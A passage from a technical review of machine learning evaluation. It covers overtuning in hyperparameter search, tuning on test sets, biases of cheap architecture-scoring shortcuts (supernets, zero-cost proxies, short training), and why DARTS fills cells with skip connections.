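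$$\text{meta-overfitting} = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \text{val}(\lambda_t^*)$$

$$\text{test regret} = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{i \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_i)$$

Overtuning compares the final choice with earlier incumbents, so it measures what the search lost by continuing. Test regret compares the final choice with every configuration the search tried, including those that were never incumbents. Meta-overfitting is the generalisation gap of the current incumbent. A hypothetical search over four configurations shows all three, with errors in per cent.

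| Configuration | Validation error | Test error | Incumbent after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 34 | A |
| B | 26 | 29 | B |
| C | 28 | 27 | B |
| D | 24 | 31 | D |

The search returns D, which has a generalisation gap of 7 points. Overtuning is 2 points because the search had earlier selected B, which has a better test score than D. Test regret is 4 points because C has the best test score, but stopping early would not have returned C.

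Overtuning requires a generalisation gap in at least one incumbent. The validation error of successive incumbents never rises, so if every incumbent's test error equalled its validation error, the test error could never rise either. The gap can be in an earlier incumbent rather than the final one. For example, a search can move from a configuration with a test error of 20 but an unlucky validation error of 30 to one that scores 25 on both.

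A gap between validation and test error is not enough to cause overtuning, and a gap that is the same for every configuration can never cause it. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, a search moves from a configuration with a validation error of 0.30 and a test error of 0.40 to one with errors of 0.20 and 0.35. The gap widens from 0.10 to 0.15, but the search was right to choose the second configuration because its test error is lower.

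### How often tuning goes backwards

To find out how common overtuning is, Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs with both validation and test results. They divided the overtuning in each run by the largest improvement in test error that any incumbent had achieved over the first configuration. On this scale, 0.1 means the search lost a tenth of its best gain, and anything above 1 means it ended with a worse model than it started with.

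About 60 per cent of runs showed no overtuning, and 70 per cent lost less than a tenth of the gain. About 10 per cent lost all of it or more. These percentages cover only runs in which some incumbent improved the test result by at least 0.001, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1. They leave out the other 38.5 per cent of runs because dividing by an improvement close to zero would have given meaningless numbers. The excluded runs include any in which no later incumbent beat the first configuration on the test data, so tuning could only do harm. The 10 per cent is therefore not the share of all runs that end badly.

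Overtuning also varied greatly between collections. One collection of neural networks for regression had almost none. In two others, more than half the runs had some, and more than 15 per cent lost the entire gain.

One collection of runs crossed four learning algorithms with three metrics, three data sizes and four ways of splitting the data, which allowed a closer look at the causes of overtuning. Each of the 14,400 runs tried 500 random configurations on a binary classification task. Schneider and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the odds that a run shows any overtuning and another to the relative size of the overtuning when present. The table converts their coefficients into multipliers, where 0.5 means half the odds or half the relative size. A holdout is a single split, here with 80 per cent of the data for training and 20 per cent for validation.

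| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size when present |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of one holdout | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of one holdout | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | 2.06 | 0.80 |
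| CatBoost instead of a linear model | 5.0 | 14.8 |

Log loss penalises confident wrong predictions, and ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Tuning for accuracy led to overtuning less often than tuning for either of these metrics, but lost more of the gain when overtuning occurred. The choice of learning algorithm mattered most. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, has far more ways to fit the validation data than the linear model. The analysis was exploratory and left out interactions between the factors, so the multipliers are averages over quite different situations.

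Longer searches overtuned more often, but the effect levelled off. Earlier studies disagree about whether a longer search also widens the generalisation gap. Schneider and colleagues report that Fabris and Freitas (2019) found no correlation on 17 data sets, while Schröder and colleagues (2025) found a positive correlation for Bayesian optimisation on 64 data sets.

### Why famous test sets have survived reuse

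Years of use by thousands of researchers seem to have damaged standard test sets less than this kind of overfitting would suggest. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image benchmarks, following the original collection procedures. Published models lost 3 to 15 per cent of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 per cent on the new ImageNet set. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), a shift in the images largely explains these drops, and the models kept their order. Overfitting to the old test set would have changed that order, because the most heavily tuned models would have lost the most accuracy.

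Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined contests on Kaggle, a website where entrants can submit predictions repeatedly and see their score on a public part of the test data. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting to that part.

This is partly because models trained on the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes. If two classifiers are each 95 per cent accurate and their mistakes are independent, the difference between their measured accuracies on 10,000 images has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points. If only one of them is right on just 2 per cent of the images, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 points. Shared mistakes affect both scores equally, so they cannot put the wrong model first. The optimizer's curse is therefore weaker for such models than their number would suggest.

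Fregonara and colleagues directly measured the harm of selecting a model's configuration on test data, which textbooks warn against. In each run, they drew a fresh split of the data, trained 30 random configurations of a model, and picked one winner by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. They did 30 runs for each of eight models on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 configurations in total.

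Choosing configurations on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, by 0.7 to 1.6 points on a small synthetic image task, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small paraphrase-recognition task. On CIFAR-10, 48 per cent of runs showed no gain, nearly always because both selection rules had picked the same configuration. When every model on a benchmark was tuned on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places, but the best model did not change.

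Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly benign because the gain is mostly smaller than the variation between repeated runs. This understates the problem, because variation between runs goes in both directions and averages out over repetitions, whereas the gain from test-set tuning always favours whoever does it. In their CIFAR-10 results, a VGG network tuned on validation data scores 93.58 per cent, just below a 44-layer ResNet at 93.61. Tuned on the test set, the VGG network scores 93.71 and would overtake a ResNet tuned only on validation data.

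The gain that Fregonara and colleagues report is Schneider and colleagues' test regret, measured on a finite test set, and the two studies roughly agree on its size. For a neural network tuned for accuracy on one holdout, Schneider and colleagues' model gives a test regret of about 2.3 points with 500 examples and 1.3 points with 5,000. Fregonara and colleagues found similar values on the synthetic images and the paraphrase task, which had about 4,000 examples each. The harm is therefore small on large benchmarks but large enough to matter on small data sets. Fregonara and colleagues tested only random search with a small budget, and a search that learns from earlier scores could exploit the test set further.

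### What the remedies achieve

Nested cross-validation repeats the entire search inside each round of an outer cross-validation, as Ambroise and McLachlan did with gene selection, so the outer test data play no part in any choice. This corrects the performance estimate, but the search still overtunes as before. Nesting also takes much more computation. Tuning 500 configurations by five-fold cross-validation trains 2,500 models, and ten outer rounds raise that to 25,000. Cawley and Talbot argue that comparisons between methods need this protection, because a biased protocol favours whichever methods overfit the validation data most.

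Repeated cross-validation makes each score less noisy, which improves the choice, as the table of multipliers shows. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times requires training 25 models per configuration instead of one.

Reshuffling draws a new split of the data for each configuration, so that one lucky split can't influence the whole search, and it adds almost no computation. Averaged over all the settings that Schneider and colleagues analysed, it made overtuning slightly worse, raising its odds by 4 per cent and its size by 5 per cent. But with a single holdout and ROC AUC as the metric, where earlier work had suggested it would help, it cut the odds by 23 per cent, the size by 24 per cent, and test regret by 0.006. The generalisation gap in those runs grew by 0.055, so reshuffling would have been rejected if judged by the gap alone. The gap presumably grew because each configuration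 was scored on a different split, and the winner was the one whose split favoured it most.

Early stopping ends a search before it can exploit much noise. A rule by Makarova and colleagues (2022) for Bayesian optimisation stops the search when the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the uncertainty in the incumbent's validation score. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, the rule lowered the odds of overtuning by about 42 per cent and its size by about 24 per cent. These figures overstate the rule's benefit, because a search that stops after one configuration cannot overtune at all. Schneider and colleagues compare one such search, with a test error of 0.35, to a search of ten configurations whose incumbent had a test error of 0.20 at one point and 0.22 at the end. The second search overtunes but still ends with a much lower test error than the first.

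Bayesian optimisation offers another remedy, because it already fits a statistical model to all the scores. The searcher can return the configuration with the best predicted score (the posterior mean) instead of the best observed score. Each prediction also depends on the scores of similar configurations, so a lucky score is pulled back toward theirs. Lévesque (2018), whose results Schneider and colleagues summarise, tuned support vector machines on 118 data sets and found that choosing by posterior mean can improve results on new data beyond what reshuffling achieves.

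Even without this step, the Bayesian optimiser HEBO reduced the size of overtuning by 26 per cent compared with random search, though it raised the odds of overtuning by 9 per cent. It also lowered test regret by 0.002. The optimiser SMAC3 reduced the size of overtuning by a similar amount but had no significant effect on test regret.

In Lévesque's experiments, holding back a further set of data just to choose the final configuration made results on new data worse, because it left less data for the search. In 1997, Andrew Ng proposed a way to be cautious without giving up data. His method estimates how many models one can compare before the validation error becomes unreliable, then picks a model ranked somewhat below the best. On noisy synthetic data, this worked better than picking the model with the lowest validation error, but it was sometimes too cautious when there was little noise.

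## Judging architectures without training them in full

The tuning studies could train every configuration in full, so their main source of error was the finite validation sample. Architecture search usually lacks the compute to do that, so it scores candidates using weights that all of them share, a formula applied to an untrained network, a short training run, or a smaller model. Each of these shortcuts has its own systematic bias.

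Researchers check these shortcuts against tabular benchmarks, small search spaces in which someone has already trained every architecture and published the results. NAS-Bench-201, a widely used example, covers a cell with six connections that each carry one of five operations, which makes 15,625 architectures. Researchers compare the order of the final accuracies with the order of the shortcut's scores, usually by computing a rank correlation. Spearman's version correlates the two lists of ranks, while Kendall's is the share of pairs of architectures in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

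### Shared weights

A supernet contains every architecture in the search space. In the simplest way of training one, each step picks an architecture at random, runs a batch of data through its operations alone and updates only their weights. To score an architecture after training, the evaluator switches off the operations that architecture lacks and measures validation accuracy with the remaining weights. The search then needs one long training run plus a quick validation pass per candidate. *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that early searches that trained each candidate separately could take tens of thousands of GPU hours.

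The shared weights are a compromise, and some architectures lose more from it than others. Take two architectures, A and B, that share a single weight $w$. Trained alone, A would reach an error of 0.30 at $w = 1$, and B an error of 0.20 at $w = 3$. For each architecture, moving $w$ away from its ideal value adds a tenth of the squared distance to the error. If the supernet trains both equally often, $w$ settles at 2, A has an error of 0.40 and B 0.30, and B still ranks first. If it trains A three times as often as B, $w$ settles at 1.5, A has an error of 0.325 and B 0.425, and A wrongly ranks first.

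Many of the wirings in NAS-Bench-201 compute the same function, so its 15,625 cells amount to only 6,466 distinct networks. One very simple network appears in 31 versions. Ning and colleagues found that the supernet overrated simple networks that appear in many versions. When they sampled every distinct network equally often, the share of the supernet's top 5 per cent that truly belonged there rose from 21.3 to 46.7 per cent.

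They also found that a supernet underrates large networks early in training, because these learn more slowly, though less so later. Each update also overwrites weights that other architectures need, which makes the ranking unstable. NAS-Bench-301 covers the much larger DARTS space, with accuracies predicted from about 60,000 trained networks. There, the supernet's top 0.5 per cent of architectures overlapped by only about 46 per cent between consecutive checkpoints, even after 1,000 epochs. The same supernet underrated skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged. Replacing one with a particular type of convolution raised the true accuracy in 39 per cent of cases but raised the supernet's score in 95 per cent. DARTS itself picks too many skip connections, as the next section explains.

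Overall, the supernet's accuracies on NAS-Bench-301 had a Kendall correlation of 0.38 with the reference, so it ranked 69 per cent of pairs of architectures correctly. Scoring by validation loss instead of accuracy raised this to 0.51, or 76 per cent of pairs, without extra computation. Loss works better because many architectures have almost the same accuracy, while loss also reflects how confident the predictions are.

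### Random search as a yardstick

If shared weights rank candidates so poorly, a search that relies on them may do little better than chance. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared random search with ENAS, the method that introduced weight sharing. Random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, and random search that used a supernet to score the sampled architectures did better still. Yu and colleagues (2020) tested the ranking directly in a toy space of 32 recurrent cells, the building blocks of networks that process sequences. According to Ning and colleagues, the supernet's ranking did not correlate with the true ranking.

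The search space provides a second explanation. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) agrees that random search is an extremely strong baseline but notes that these experiments used spaces already known to contain mostly good architectures. White and colleagues point to an even simpler baseline, the average accuracy of all architectures in the space. If a search ends near this average, its result comes almost entirely from the space.

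*Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), by contrast, describes random search as less efficient than both heuristic and weight-sharing searches. Results from Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026), in *ZAPS*, suggest how both views can be right. They gave each method 200 true accuracies from NAS-Bench-201 on CIFAR-10. Random search found 1.4 per cent of the 100 best architectures, while the evolutionary method of Real and colleagues found 27 per cent. Yet random search's best network was on average only about 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the best in the whole space, compared with 0.1 points for evolution. A much more efficient search barely improves the final accuracy because many architectures are nearly as good as the best.

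### Scores from untrained networks

A zero-cost proxy scores a network that still has its random initial weights, usually using a single small batch of data. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 2.6 seconds per score. Several of these proxies come from research on pruning, where they estimate how much removing each weight would harm the network. The architecture's score is the sum of these estimates over all its weights.

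Synflow, one of the strongest, needs no data at all. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds the network an input made up entirely of ones, and adds up the outputs. For a plain chain of $L$ layers with weight matrices $W_1, \ldots, W_L$, this gives

$$R = \mathbf{1}^\top |W_L| \cdots |W_1| \mathbf{1}$$

The usual ReLU activations drop out because they only change negative values, and there are none. Synflow then multiplies each weight by the derivative of $R$ with respect to it and adds up the results:

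$$\text{synflow} = \sum_i |\theta_i| \frac{\partial R}{\partial |\theta_i|} = L R$$

The last step holds because $R$ is linear in the weights of any one layer, so each layer's terms add up to exactly $R$.

If the initial weights are normal with variance $2/m$, where $m$ is the number of inputs to each unit, their absolute values average $1.13/\sqrt{m}$, so each layer multiplies the signal by about $1.13\sqrt{m}$. With 64 channels and no normalisation layers, a 3×3 convolution has 576 inputs per unit and 36,864 parameters, and multiplies the signal by 27. A 1×1 convolution has 64 inputs per unit and 4,096 parameters, and multiplies the signal by 9. Average pooling and skip connections have no parameters and leave the signal unchanged. Synflow therefore ranks these operations by parameter count, and nothing in its formula depends on the task.

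Ning and colleagues found that the architectures synflow scored highest were excessively large. The synflow score is not an exact parameter count, because layers in sequence multiply the score but only add to the number of parameters. Krishnakumar and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 and 0.62 between the score and parameter count in the two search spaces where they measured it.

Other proxies have different biases. Snip, grad-norm and fisher depend on the size of gradients, so they give higher scores to networks without skip connections, where gradients explode. Nwot gives a network a higher score when different images in the batch activate different ReLU units. Ning and colleagues found that it scores shallow networks or those with small filters higher. In the DARTS space, though, Krishnakumar and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.95 between nwot and parameter count, so the direction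 of a bias can depend on the search space.

Krishnakumar and colleagues also tried to remove these biases by dividing a proxy's score by the sum of the property it favours and an adjustable constant. On one data set, reducing synflow's bias towards cells with many operations raised its correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71, but removing the bias completely lowered it to 0.64. For the l2-norm proxy, which measures the size of the weights, removing a bias towards convolutions cut the correlation from 0.42 to 0.10. Most of this proxy's usefulness came from that bias, since convolutions usually improve a network.

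*NAS-Bench-360* (2021) points out that zero-cost proxies need only slightly less total computation than weight sharing, because most of the computation still goes into training the chosen architecture. In the DARTS space, a supernet search takes about 0.4 GPU-days, a zero-cost search about 0.05, and full training of the winner about 1.5. Switching to the zero-cost search therefore cuts the total from about 1.9 to about 1.55 GPU-days.

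### Whether any proxy beats counting parameters

Krishnakumar and colleagues computed 13 proxies on 28 combinations of search space and task. Four were simple baselines, including parameter count and the number of arithmetic operations in one forward pass (FLOPs). No proxy did well everywhere. Nwot and FLOPs had the highest rank correlations with accuracy across the benchmarks. Snip and grasp did well on NAS-Bench-201, where almost every proxy does well, but elsewhere they did worse on average than parameter count and FLOPs. On some tasks, such as predicting the layout of a room, all the proxies did poorly.

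Developers of newer proxies, including Qiao, Xu and Huang (2024) in *TG-NAS* and Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation*, made the same complaint about earlier ones. Such comparisons between proxies are hard to interpret because each paper samples and scores architectures differently. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, therefore re-ran most of the leading proxies under one protocol. The table gives each proxy's Spearman correlation with accuracy. The first three search spaces vary the operations and wiring, and the last varies only the number of channels.

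| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | Size space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Synflow | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Nwot | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| GradSign | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| ZiCo | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| AZ-NAS (combines four measures) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that no single proxy robustly beats parameter count in both kinds of space. In their own figures, however, ZiCo, which rewards gradients that are large and steady across samples, beats parameter count in all four spaces. Its lead on the size space is only 0.017, and some of the figures for TransNAS-Bench-101 come from earlier work. In a test on vision transformers that did not include ZiCo, parameter count had an average correlation of 0.45, higher than any other method without access to true accuracies.

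ZiCo's better ranking did not lead to a better choice of architecture, however. Yang and colleagues drew five samples of 3,000 architectures from NAS-Bench-201 and recorded the accuracy of the architecture each score ranked first. ZiCo's picks averaged 93.71, 70.73 and 42.80 per cent on the benchmark's three data sets. The picks made by parameter count, FLOPs and GradSign had the same averages, presumably because all four scores ranked the same large networks first.

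### Short training

Training every candidate for a few epochs measures learning, which no score from an untrained network can do. But it ranks the candidates correctly only if their learning curves do not cross between the end of the short run and the end of the full one. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed that the curves for different learning rates cross in a predictable way. They studied searches that tune the training procedure itself, where each evaluation has to simulate training and so can cover only a small part of a full run.

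They analysed a toy problem in which the loss is quadratic and the gradients are noisy. An invented version has one steep direction and one shallow direction with a hundredth of the curvature. Each direction contributes 0.5 to the starting loss, and random noise with a variance of one disturbs the gradient in the steep direction only. After $t$ steps with learning rate $\alpha$, the expected loss is

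$$\frac{1}{2}\left[q^t + \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\left(1 - q^t\right)\right] + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.01\alpha\right)^{2t} \quad \text{where} \quad q = (1-\alpha)^2$$

The term in square brackets belongs to the steep direction and the last term to the shallow one.

| Steps | Loss, learning rate 0.1 | Loss, learning rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

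The lower rate does better at first because it averages out the noise in the steep direction, while the higher rate keeps overshooting there. But the higher rate makes much faster progress in the shallow direction, and that progress determines the outcome of a long run. Most real training lowers the learning rate towards the end, which widens the gap. If the higher rate drops to 0.1 for the last ten of the 200 steps, its final loss is 0.12. An evaluator that stops after ten steps will choose the wrong rate every time, even with no randomness in its measurements.

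Wu and colleagues found on standard data sets that a horizon of 100 steps, typical for this kind of search, led to learning rates several orders of magnitude too low. Architecture search has a similar bias, which favoured the shallow networks in the eight-network example.

### Small models

Researchers can also keep the training run long and shrink the model or the data set, as in the program search in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Its candidates were optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in a network's weights. The search scored them on small training tasks that it could run many times, then promoted the promising ones in stages to larger models and longer runs. The paper lists the large gap between the small tasks and the real ones as one of the two main difficulties, along with the size of the space of programs.

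The search produced Lion, which keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and updates it with each new gradient $g$. The direction of each step is

$$u = \text{sign}\left(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1) g\right), \quad \text{then} \quad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2) g$$

Lion's sign function makes every weight move by the same amount, apart from a separate term that shrinks the weights. Lion stores one running average per weight, while the standard optimiser AdamW stores two, so Lion needs less memory. The paper reports that Lion works well across different architectures, data sets and tasks, so at least one winner of a small-scale search transferred beyond that search.

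A method that beats another on small models may also beat it on large ones, but by a different margin. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) compared ten optimisers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had claimed that alternatives to AdamW reach the same result 1.4 to 2 times as fast. When every optimiser was carefully tuned, the fastest ones, which multiply the gradient by a matrix instead of scaling each entry separately, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Even the largest models tested were small for language models, so the study does not show whether any advantage remains at full scale.

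Wen and colleagues also caution against comparing optimisers partway through a run, because their ranking can change as the learning rate falls. A search that combines small models with short runs is exposed to both errors.

### A high correlation with a random order at the top

A search returns its top candidate, but a rank correlation counts mistakes at the bottom as heavily as mistakes at the top. Imagine a proxy that sorts all architectures correctly into $k$ groups of equal size and orders them at random within each group. Its Spearman correlation is

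$$1 - \frac{1}{k^2}$$

A proxy can reach a rank correlation of 0.75 with final performance just by separating the better half of architectures from the worse half. Sorting them into quarters raises the correlation to 0.94, but its top-ranked architecture is still a random draw from the best quarter, which contains about 3,900 architectures on NAS-Bench-201.

Even without such groups, the correlation shrinks when only good candidates are left. If score and accuracy are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the correlation among the top 1 per cent by score is only 0.38, because their scores differ so little. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) reports a similar drop in practice. The rank correlation between short and longer training was 0.90 for 20 random networks, but 0.73 for 20 networks proposed by a trained search, which were better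 on the whole. Ning and colleagues likewise found that supernets identified the worst 5 per cent of architectures more reliably than the best 5 per cent in four of the five spaces they studied.

The architectures a proxy ranks highest can be worse than a random selection. In Touayouch and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, nwot had the highest rank correlation of the 13 proxies, at 0.775. None of its top 200 architectures was among the true top 100, although a random choice of 200 would include one or two. The best of its 200 was also slightly less accurate than the best of 200 random ones. Synflow had a lower correlation, but its top 200 contained 22 of the true top 100 and a network about as good as the best in the space. The normal model, in which a higher correlation always means a better winner, fails here because nwot's errors are not spread evenly. A likely cause is the preference for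 small filters that Ning and colleagues observed, which would push the same kind of network to the top.

### What combining and staging recover

Simple voting among proxies often fails, even though proxies with different faults should correct one another. Ning and colleagues let the three best proxies vote on each pair of architectures and did no better than with the best one alone. In Touayouch and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ranking architectures by the product of all 13 proxies' ranks found none of the true top 100, and neither did combining synflow with two other proxies. Many proxies measure nearly the same thing, so the errors they share outweigh the other proxies' votes. Parameter count and FLOPs, for example, have a rank correlation of 0.996.

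Combinations work better when a model learns from some true accuracies how much to rely on each proxy. Krishnakumar and colleagues trained a predictor on 100 fully trained architectures from NAS-Bench-201. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the true accuracies when it used only a description of each architecture. Adding all 13 proxies raised the correlation to 0.91, and the proxies alone did just as well.

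Touayouch and colleagues went further and let the predictor choose which architectures to train next. With 200 true accuracies in total, their search found 52 per cent of the true top 100 on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 per cent for the best competing method. Without the proxies, it found 31 per cent. They chose the starting proxies using true accuracies from the whole space, which a real search could not do. However, proxies selected on one data set worked about as well on another, so this advantage probably explains little of the gain. The method did not clearly beat the strongest competing methods at finding the single best network on CIFAR-10.

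Yang and colleagues measured the contribution of combined proxies separately from that of a little training. They first ranked the architectures in NAS-Bench-201 by a consensus of five scores computed without training, dropping any score that contradicted the others. They then trained about 1,000 architectures for 30 of the usual 200 epochs, extrapolated the learning curves, and fitted a model that corrects the consensus across the whole space. This takes as much compute as 150 full training runs, or about 1 per cent of the compute needed to train every architecture. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100.

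| Method | Rank correlation | Accuracy of the chosen network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.73 | 70.7 |
| Consensus of five scores | 0.93 | 71.1 |
| Consensus corrected by short training | 0.95 | 73.3 |
| Best available | 1.00 | 73.4 |

The consensus greatly improved the ranking but raised the winner's accuracy by only 0.4 points. Short training barely changed the correlation but recovered nearly all the remaining accuracy. In the DARTS space, the gain in ranking disappeared when Yang and colleagues shuffled the learning curves among the architectures, so the gain came from the training runs.

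The corrected ranking can still put a bad candidate first. In the space that varies only the number of channels, it ordered the networks much better overall than the consensus did, but one misleading early curve put a network with 67.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the top. A staged search avoided this mistake by taking a shortlist from the consensus and training each shortlisted network for 14 epochs before choosing one. The chosen network reached 70.2 per cent, close to the shortlist's best of 70.7 per cent. Successive halving, which starts from random candidates and repeatedly drops the weaker ones as training continues, reached 68.2 per cent with the same amount of training.

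Yang and colleagues also tested their methods in the full DARTS space, where the best network cannot be looked up. Each method chose one network from the same pool of 100,000, and the researchers trained each chosen network from scratch five times. The network chosen by AZ-NAS had a test error of 3.11 per cent, no better than the 3.09 per cent of a randomly chosen one, and the network chosen by consensus had an error of 3.04 per cent. The version with short training found a network with an error of 2.81 per cent after a search of 1.76 GPU-days. DARTS had used a supernet to find a network with a reported error of 2.76 per cent in 0.4 GPU-days.

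## Why gradient-based architecture search fills networks with skip connections

DARTS can find a competitive image network in a few GPU-days, but on slightly different search spaces it often returns networks made mostly of skip connections, which have no weights to train. Its validation score keeps improving while the networks get worse, so the score can't be used to detect the problem.

### How DARTS turns a choice into a mixture

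Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, search for a cell, which has 14 edges in their image networks. Each edge can carry one of eight operations: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, a skip connection, or a "zero" operation that stands for no connection. Gradient descent can't make a discrete choice, so every edge computes all eight operations and adds up the results in adjustable shares. For an input $x$, the edge outputs

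$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_o p_o \, o(x) \quad \text{where} \quad p_o = \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}$$

The mixture parameters $\alpha$ can take any value, and the formula for $p_o$, called a softmax, turns them into positive shares that add up to one. DARTS then alternates between two steps on separate parts of the data:

1. Adjust $\alpha$ slightly to reduce the validation loss $L_{val}(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{train}(w, \alpha), \alpha)$.
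2. Adjust the network weights $w$ slightly to reduce the training loss $L_{train}(w, \alpha)$.

Ideally, step 1 would use weights fully trained for the current $\alpha$. DARTS approximates them with a single training step of size $\xi$. Setting $\xi$ to zero skips that step, which is faster but gave worse results.

When the search ends, DARTS extracts a cell from the mixture. On each edge it selects the operation with the largest share, ignoring "zero", and for each node it keeps the two incoming edges whose selected operations have the largest shares. It throws away the trained weights, stacks more copies of the cell than the search used, and trains this larger network from scratch.

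DARTS can select an operation for an edge even when that operation has a small share. If a skip connection has 20 per cent and each of the four convolutions has 15, DARTS keeps the skip connection, although the convolutions together supplied 60 per cent of the output during the search.

### Better mixtures, worse networks

Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, ran DARTS on four reduced search spaces. S1 offers two operations per edge, preselected as the strongest by repeated DARTS searches. S2 offers a skip connection and a 3×3 convolution on every edge, and S3 adds the zero operation. DARTS put skip connections on almost every edge in these three spaces, even though they are subsets of the original space and should be easier to search. S4 offers a convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise.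 DARTS chose noise for five of the eight edges in the cell.

The mixture's validation error converged normally in all four spaces. But when Zela and colleagues extracted the current cell every five epochs and trained it from scratch, the test error of these networks rose after a certain point. In hyperparameter tuning, this is called overtuning. They saw the same pattern in a space of 81 architectures, all of which they had trained beforehand. DARTS came close to the best one, then moved away from it around epoch 40.

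Filling a network with skip connections can drastically reduce its accuracy. *DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 54.30 per cent for DARTS on NAS-Bench-201, with no variation between runs, while the best architecture reaches 94.37 per cent.

### Proxy exploitation and premature convergence together

The proxy in DARTS is the validation loss of the mixture, while the target is the accuracy of the extracted network after training. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to an edge's output. The gradient for one mixture parameter is then

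$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_o} = p_o \; g \cdot \left(o(x) - \bar{o}(x)\right)$$

DARTS therefore raises an operation's share when moving the edge's output slightly toward that operation's output would reduce the loss. This is a sensible way to improve a mixture while all its operations keep running. But extraction removes all but one of them at once, and the gradient does not measure how well the remaining operation performs alone.

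The same formula helps explain why the search settles on one operation before finding better cells. Under plain gradient descent, $p_o$ also multiplies the gradient for the operation's own weights, so a convolution that loses half its share learns half as fast. A skip connection has no weights to train, so a small share does not impair it.

Neither a longer search nor a restart solves this. Chu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues (2019), in which much longer searches ended with no trainable operations in the cell. Restarting helped in the eight-network example at the start because it introduced a new kind of candidate, but restarting DARTS on NAS-Bench-201 leads to the same poor result because the proxy has the same bias each time.

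### Overfitting and sharp minima

In *DARTS+*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attribute the excess of skip connections to overfitting of the network weights. In their searches, the mixture reached 99 per cent accuracy on its training data but only 88 per cent on the validation data for CIFAR-10 and 60 per cent for CIFAR-100. They argue that early layers still produce features that work on validation images, while later layers have overfitted the training images, so skip connections that carry the early features forward reduce the validation loss. When they let each stage of the network have its own cell, the first cells consisted mostly of convolutions and the last mostly of skip connections. DARTS normally uses one cell design throughout, so the skip connections selected because of the later layers appear across the whole network.

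One repair stops the search as soon as a cell contains two skip connections, which assumes that two is about the right number in any search space. An earlier method, P-DARTS, also limited the number to two. Chu and colleagues compare setting such a limit to touching the test set, because the limit imposes a strong prior on the answer. Without this limit and a related safeguard, P-DARTS had an average error of about 3.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, which was worse than that of DARTS.

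Zela and colleagues looked instead at the shape of the validation loss around the final $\alpha$. They measured its sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to $\alpha$. This eigenvalue gives the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. *Efficient Architecture Search via Bi-level Data Pruning* (2023) uses a Taylor expansion to show why it might matter. If $\alpha^\dagger$ is the minimum and $\hat{\alpha}$ the extracted architecture, then approximately

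$$L_{val}(\hat{\alpha}) - L_{val}(\alpha^\dagger) \approx \frac{1}{2} (\hat{\alpha} - \alpha^\dagger)^\top H (\hat{\alpha} - \alpha^\dagger) \le \frac{1}{2} \lambda_{max} \lVert \hat{\alpha} - \alpha^\dagger \rVert^2$$

Extraction moves $\alpha$ a long way, so it can raise the loss considerably if the minimum is sharp. Across 24 architectures from S1, the largest eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with test error. Zela and colleagues therefore stop the search when this eigenvalue grows by more than a third within five epochs, and return the architecture from five epochs earlier. This lowered the average test error in all twelve combinations of search space and data set they tried.

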